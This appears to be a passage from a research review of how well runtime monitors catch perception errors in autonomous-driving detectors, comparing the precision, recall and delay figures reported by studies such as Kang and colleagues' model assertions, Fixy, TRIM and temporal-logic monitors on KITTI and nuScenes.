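The test favored the method because the alternative scenes were the simulator's ground truth with a little noise added, as if the fault monitor had found every fault and reconstructed the missing objects almost perfectly. The best result is also probably somewhat optimistic because it comes from comparing several settings on the same 100 scenarios.

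The statistical guarantee doesn't seem to cover that best setting either. With 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, the paper's formula allows for a sampling error of √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.039. The best setting places θ at the 99th percentile, and 0.99 + 0.039 exceeds 1, so the guaranteed relative risk is zero and the monitor should never raise an alarm. The software probably used a looser calculation, such as treating the largest sampled risk as the maximum. A guarantee at the 99th percentile would need about 15,000 samples. At the 95th percentile, 1,000 samples are enough, and the method had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.96.

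## How well monitors catch real errors in driving data and simulators

The precision and recall of the relative-risk method were measured in a simulator, which recorded each car's true position. On real roads, researchers have to establish the ground truth separately, and few studies of perception monitors have done so. No published test of a TQTL or STPL monitor seems to report both precision and recall for a running detector. The closest evidence comes from similar checks written without a formal logic, and most of it concerns detectors that are now several years old.

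### What a test has to measure

Precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of errors caught) depend on whether researchers count frames or events. Suppose a detector loses a cyclist in frames 10 through 20. The rule against vanishing objects is broken only at frame 10, so the monitor raises one alarm. Its recall is 9% if each of the 11 frames counts as an error, but 100% if the whole loss counts as one event.

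The source of a study's ground truth determines which figures it can report. Reviewing a sample of alarms by hand gives the precision but not the recall, because nobody has looked for errors where the monitor raised no alarm. Measuring recall requires labels for the whole recording, a simulator, or injected errors, such as the position offsets that Buerkle and colleagues injected. Estimating a recall of around 50% to within 5 percentage points also requires nearly 400 independent errors.

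Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate a monitor on whether it detects the network's wrong predictions, not on whether it detects unusual inputs. They also want researchers to test it against every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies, since a monitor that works well in fog may not work on unfamiliar objects.

Delay is the time from the start of an error to the alarm. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows how short it must be. In simulated highway driving, the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from the perception output. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

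With only two labelled frames per second, nuScenes can't reliably reveal errors this short.

A test should also measure whether the errors matter for safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid it, and a falsely detected one by how much speed the car would lose. A car travelling at 15 m/s must brake at 15² / (2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s² to stop before hitting a stationary object 30 m ahead, but at only 1.1 m/s² if the object is 100 m ahead.

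On the driving datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of errors scored below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose. Where 93% did, a monitor could in principle catch only those errors, giving it a recall of 93%, and miss every error that mattered. Kaul and colleagues intend their scores for finding important failures in recordings and don't consider them a substitute for closed-loop safety tests.

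### An occlusion rule applied to KITTI's labels

In the best-known result for STPL on real driving data, Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated the human labels in the 21 labelled sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark as the output of a perception system. The labels grade how much of each object is hidden, with values such as "partly occluded" and "largely occluded". The researchers checked the "largely occluded" labels using their rule that an object detected with high confidence may disappear only behind another object.

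The monitor found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. In sequence 0008, it checked 390 images in less than two seconds and flagged frames 11, 15 and 261. In each, a car went from "partly occluded" in the previous frame to "largely occluded".

The rule presumably counts a car as gone once it is "largely occluded", then looks for another object whose box overlaps the car's. If so, a correct label could also raise an alarm, because the car may be behind a tree or a wall that has no box. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe the three flagged labels as wrong, but they don't report the rule's precision on the 17 sequences or estimate how many wrong labels it missed. The four sequences without alarms may have accurate labels, or few cars that pass behind anything.

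This experiment shows that a temporal formula can quickly pick out labels for a person to review. It doesn't show how often the rule would catch a detector's failures, because no detector was run. *AutoVDC* (2025), which uses vision-language models to clean datasets, confirms that KITTI's labels contain errors of this general kind. It reports 39 genuine errors in its KITTI test set, including boxes around objects that were almost completely hidden in the camera image.

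*Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) presents open-source software that checks annotation files against rules, without using the sensor data. It flagged 35,931 errors among 1,651,208 annotation elements that human reviewers had already checked. The researchers then reviewed every flagged error by hand, which let them measure precision. For six error types, every alarm was correct. Stricter limits on the size of three-dimensional boxes can flag correct boxes, while looser limits can miss errors. The review doesn't measure recall because it covered only the flagged annotations.

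### Comparing detectors with TQTL

Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used TQTL to compare two object detection networks, YOLO and SqueezeDet, in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019). They monitored each network's output on video and used the results to measure its quality. They propose this method for cases where there are no human labels to score a detector against.

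The method was meant to test detectors before deployment. In an article from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where he was a doctoral student, Balakrishnan compares it to car crash tests. He expects it to help developers find errors faster and use them for further training.

Comparing how well two networks satisfy a formula, without ground truth, doesn't measure precision or recall. The network that satisfies the formula better isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, a detector that finds only two of ten cyclists but never loses them satisfies a rule against vanishing objects, while a detector that finds all ten but briefly loses each one violates it.

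In a later study, *Safety Monitoring for Pedestrian Detection in Adverse Conditions*, Mallick and colleagues (2023) ran YOLO on poorly lit videos and used PerceMon to count violations of TQTL formulas about object consistency. They then applied a second network, specialised for adverse conditions, as a reference, which makes the comparison more informative.

Both networks receive the same video, so a pedestrian who really walks behind a wall should cause both to violate the rule. A violation by only one network is therefore better evidence of an error than a violation by a network monitored alone. If both networks miss a pedestrian from the start, neither violates the rule.

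### How often older detectors changed their output

Tung and colleagues reported consistency scores of 83.2% to 97.1%, which give an idea of how many violations a monitor would have to handle. They tested four detectors on videos from the MOT Challenge, a people-tracking benchmark whose human labels identify each person across frames. They counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7.

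Even at the highest score, of the people present in two neighbouring frames, the detector found 2.9% in only one frame. With five people in view and 30 frames per second, that would be 5 × 30 × 0.029 = 4.4 changes per second, rising to about 25 at the lowest score. Each change would violate a rule that objects must not appear or vanish between neighbouring frames, unless an exception applied.

These four detectors date from 2015 to 2017, and newer ones may flicker less. The more accurate detectors were also more consistent, but when Tung and colleagues brightened the images and raised their contrast, all four became slightly more consistent and three became slightly less accurate. Sharpening and compressing the images improved both measures for every detector, and raised the consistency of one by 5.1 percentage points.

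### Hand-written checks on traffic video and nuScenes

Kang and colleagues (2020) measured the precision of their checks, which they call model assertions, by manually reviewing 50 randomly chosen alarms from each. They ran three checks on night-time video from a fixed traffic camera and compared lidar and camera detections on nuScenes.

| Check | Raises an alarm if | Alarms that pointed to a detector error |
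|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon reappears | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera boxes don't match | 98% |

The remaining flicker and appear alarms were also caused by real mistakes, but in the code that matched objects between frames. When Kang and colleagues counted those mistakes as errors too, both checks had a precision of 100%. An alarm from either check was therefore good evidence of an error, but slightly weaker evidence that the detector had made it.

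The figures are approximate because there are only 50 alarms per check. The true precision of the appear check could plausibly be from 76% to 95%, and even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are compatible with a true precision of about 94%. By Bayes' rule, the detectors' many errors also raise these precision figures.

The study reports a check's recall on errors in human labels, but doesn't measure how many of the detectors' errors the checks missed. Kang and colleagues bought labels from Scale AI, a labelling company, for 1,000 random frames of the traffic video. They checked all 469 boxes by hand and found 32 with the wrong class. An automatic check that each object kept the same class across frames caught 4 of the 32, or 12.5%.

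One likely reason for this low recall is that the frames were chosen at random, so many vehicles may have appeared in only one frame, leaving nothing to compare. Another is that a labeller can make the same mistake about a vehicle every time, which would also affect a monitor that reads every frame.

The alarms were useful for training. Kang and colleagues used their checks to correct detections automatically, for example by adding a box where an object had flickered out. After further training on 1,000 frames of the traffic video, the detector's accuracy score on a different day rose from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100. Training on lidar detections raised the camera detector's score on nuScenes from 10.6 to 14.1. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the checks in real-time systems, and note that the checks could add delay in a car.

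### Learning which objects are implausible

Hand-written checks use fixed thresholds and don't rank their alarms by importance. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, replace the thresholds with probabilities learned from existing labels. Their system, Fixy, learns the usual size and speed of objects in each class, then scores every track (one object's detections over time).

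A track's score is the average logarithm of its probabilities. In one example, a truck has two box volumes with likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.39 and a speed with a likelihood of 0.21:

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17

Fixy searches for objects that human labellers missed by ranking the tracks that a lidar detector found but the labels omit, with the most plausible first. It ranks the least plausible tracks first when searching for the detector's errors.

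The researchers tested the first use on the public Lyft Level 5 driving dataset and on their own data. They reviewed the ten highest-ranked tracks and compared them with alarms from the 2020 consistency check:

| Method | Precision on Lyft data | Precision on internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixy | 69% | 76% |
| 2020 check, alarms ordered by detector confidence | 39% | 71% |
| 2020 check, alarms in random order | 32% | 49% |

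Fixy's advantage over the confidence ordering almost disappears on the internal data. The detector was trained on labels that experts had already audited, so its confidence was probably a better guide. The figures for both datasets are likely to be higher than in ordinary use, because the Lyft figures cover only scenes in which the researchers had found errors and the internal figures come from a scene that had failed an audit.

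To measure recall, the researchers searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the labellers had missed. Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates for each class included 18 of them, a recall of 75%. With so few objects from a single scene, the true recall could be anywhere between about 53% and 90%. Fixy also found a motorcycle that an earlier internal audit had missed. It was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it for all but less than a second.

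The second use is closer to runtime monitoring because it needs no human labels. On five Lyft scenes, 82% of Fixy's ten highest-ranked candidates were real errors by the lidar detector. A method that picks detections near the confidence threshold reached 42%. Some of the errors Fixy found had confidence as high as 95%.

Kang and colleagues first removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox checks could find. Fixy then found about another 41 errors, if each scene supplied ten candidates. Many were in tracks that had no gaps and lasted more than two frames, so the flicker and appear checks did not apply to them. In one example, a truck's boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed in an unlikely way.

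Fixy processes a 15-second scene in under five seconds, but it ranks candidate errors after the recording ends. To use it in a car, an engineer would have to choose a score at which to raise an alarm, and the study doesn't measure the false-alarm rate at any threshold.

### Temporal and stereo checks on KITTI and Oxford RobotCar

*Failing to Learn* describes a system that looks only for missed cars. Its temporal check uses a tracker to predict each detected car's box in the next frame. If no detection in that frame overlaps the predicted box by at least 50%, the system records a suspected miss. Its stereo check does the same between the left and right images of a stereo camera. A classifier then uses features such as the box's size, position and overlap with other detections to decide which suspected misses are real.

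The researchers trained the detectors and the classifier only on images from a video game, then tested them on KITTI, using the human labels as ground truth. They report average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Detector | Temporal check alone | Temporal with classifier | Stereo check alone | Stereo with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
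| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The classifier checks only suspected misses, so the score of 0.94 leaves out every missed car that the first step didn't flag, including any that the detector never found. The score therefore doesn't mean that the system found 94% of missed cars.

Adding the recovered cars to RRC's detections raised its F1 score on KITTI from 83.95% to 87.52%. If every box was correct, RRC's recall rose from 72% to 78%, so the system recovered roughly a fifth of the cars RRC had missed. The share would be higher if some boxes were wrong.

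The temporal check alone worked better with RRC, the most accurate detector, than with the other two. A phantom that appears in one frame and not in the next looks like a missed car, so a detector with fewer phantoms also causes fewer false alarms. In the Bayes' rule calculation, a better detector makes each alarm less likely to be real, but that calculation keeps the false-alarm rate constant.

The two checks found largely different errors. With RRC on KITTI, the temporal check reported 1,335 errors and the stereo check reported 1,509, with only 493 in common.

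The researchers also ran the system on recordings from the Oxford RobotCar dataset, which had no labels for the cars. With RRC, it reported 6,272 errors in overcast weather and 5,798 in sunshine, from about the same number of images. Without labels, these counts don't show how many of the reported errors were real. A map of the alarms was more useful. It showed that several junctions had about twice as many alarms per frame as others that looked similar. The researchers suggest that developers test more at such places.

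### When the ground truth is wrong

Precision and recall are only as accurate as the labels used to compute them. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a careful relabelling of 97 KITTI images. The researchers removed 41 of the 566 original boxes and added 430, so 45% of the boxes in the corrected set were new. Nearly all the added boxes marked cars, most of them distant, partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also finds that most label errors in KITTI concern small objects.

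If a monitor raises 100 alarms about missed cars and 70 match labelled cars, its measured precision is 70%. If 15 of the other 30 point to real cars that the labellers overlooked, its true precision is 85%. Missing labels can also distort recall. If the detector and the labels both omit a car, the test doesn't count an error, so the monitor's measured recall doesn't fall when it raises no alarm. Many benchmarks ignore small or largely hidden objects, which reduces both effects but leaves those objects out of the test.

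*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that some boxes in widely used driving datasets are also in the wrong position, by up to 2.5 m. The errors are largest for fast-moving objects because the lidar scans different parts of the scene at slightly different times. A temporal rule about plausible movement could then fail on the labels themselves, and a detector that reported the correct position would appear wrong when checked against them.

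### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

TRIM, the learned monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues, has the most complete recent results on real sensor data. The test covers a corridor 50 m ahead of the car and 5.5 m to each side. The detector misses a road user in this corridor if it reports no object of the same class within 3 m of them. The researchers split the data by scene, so no test frames come from drives the monitor trained on.

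When set to catch 80% of the frames with a miss, TRIM also flags 50% of the frames without one. On the 6,019 test frames, that is about 734 correct alarms and 2,561 false ones, a precision of 22%, compared with 15% for flagging frames at random. At a recall of 99%, every version of the monitor flags more than 90% of the frames without a miss, so it barely distinguishes them from frames with one.

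These results don't report how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. The labels show whether a frame contains a miss, not when the miss began, so a correct alarm may come long after the detector lost the object. Under the 3 m limit, a badly placed box can also count as a miss. If the nuScenes labels had position errors of up to 2.5 m, these alone could use up most of that limit.

*LSRE* (2025) presents a monitor that flags risky driving situations rather than perception errors. The researchers ran it on 30 minutes of uneventful driving in CARLA, so every alarm was false. The monitor flagged 8.29% of frames at first, and 0.98% after they added a filter that makes its output change less readily. At 25 frames per second, the lower rate would still be about 15 flagged frames a minute, although neighbouring frames may belong to the same event. The test can't show how the filter affects recall,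 because there was nothing to detect.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two road tests in which a person partly blocked a stop sign. At 10 mph, the system detected the sign with high confidence and then lost it, which a temporal rule could catch. At 25 mph, the predictions initially agreed that there was no sign and the detection came late, so a consistency check would have had nothing to compare until then. Both tests ended in an unsafe condition.

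Error rates have been measured for the image-based monitors from Kapoor and colleagues and from Hoxha and colleagues, but not for catching a detector's errors on the road. PerceMon's published results from CARLA are computing times, not error rates.

No one seems to have published figures on how well monitors catch errors in deployed fleets. The US investigation of Tesla's camera monitor relies on crash reports, which can't show how often the monitor worked or raised false alarms.

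### Results side by side

The table covers the studies of object detections and labels. "Not measured" means that the study reports no figure for the errors in question.

| Study and design | Source of truth | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hekmatnejad and colleagues: STPL rule on KITTI labels | No independent truth | Not measured | Not measured |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues: TQTL on YOLO and SqueezeDet | None needed | Not measured | Not measured |
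| Tung and colleagues: consistency of four detectors | Human labels with identities | No monitor tested | No monitor tested |
| Kang and colleagues: hand-written checks on detectors | Review of 50 alarms per check | 88–100% | Not measured |
| Kang and colleagues: class check on human labels | Review of all 469 boxes | Not measured | 12.5% |
| Kang and colleagues: Fixy on missing labels | Review of top candidates, and a full audit of one scene | 69% and 76% | 75% in one scene |
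| Kang and colleagues: Fixy on detector errors | Review of top candidates | 82% | Not measured |
| *Failing to Learn*: temporal and stereo checks on KITTI | Human labels | Average precision of 0.77–0.94 with classifier | Not measured for all misses |
| *Failing to Learn*: the same checks on Oxford RobotCar | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| Yatbaz and colleagues: TRIM on nuScenes | Human labels | 22% | 80% |

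The precision figures aren't directly comparable. Fixy's figures cover a short list of its best candidates, the 2020 figures cover a random sample of alarms, and TRIM's figure covers every frame it flagged at one setting.

Only TRIM reports recall for a running detector's misses on real roads, and it doesn't use temporal logic. Antonante and colleagues measured precision and recall for Apollo in simulation, also without a temporal formula. None of the studies in the table measures the delay between a real detector error and the alarm, or reports recall separately for errors that would have forced a car to brake or swerve.
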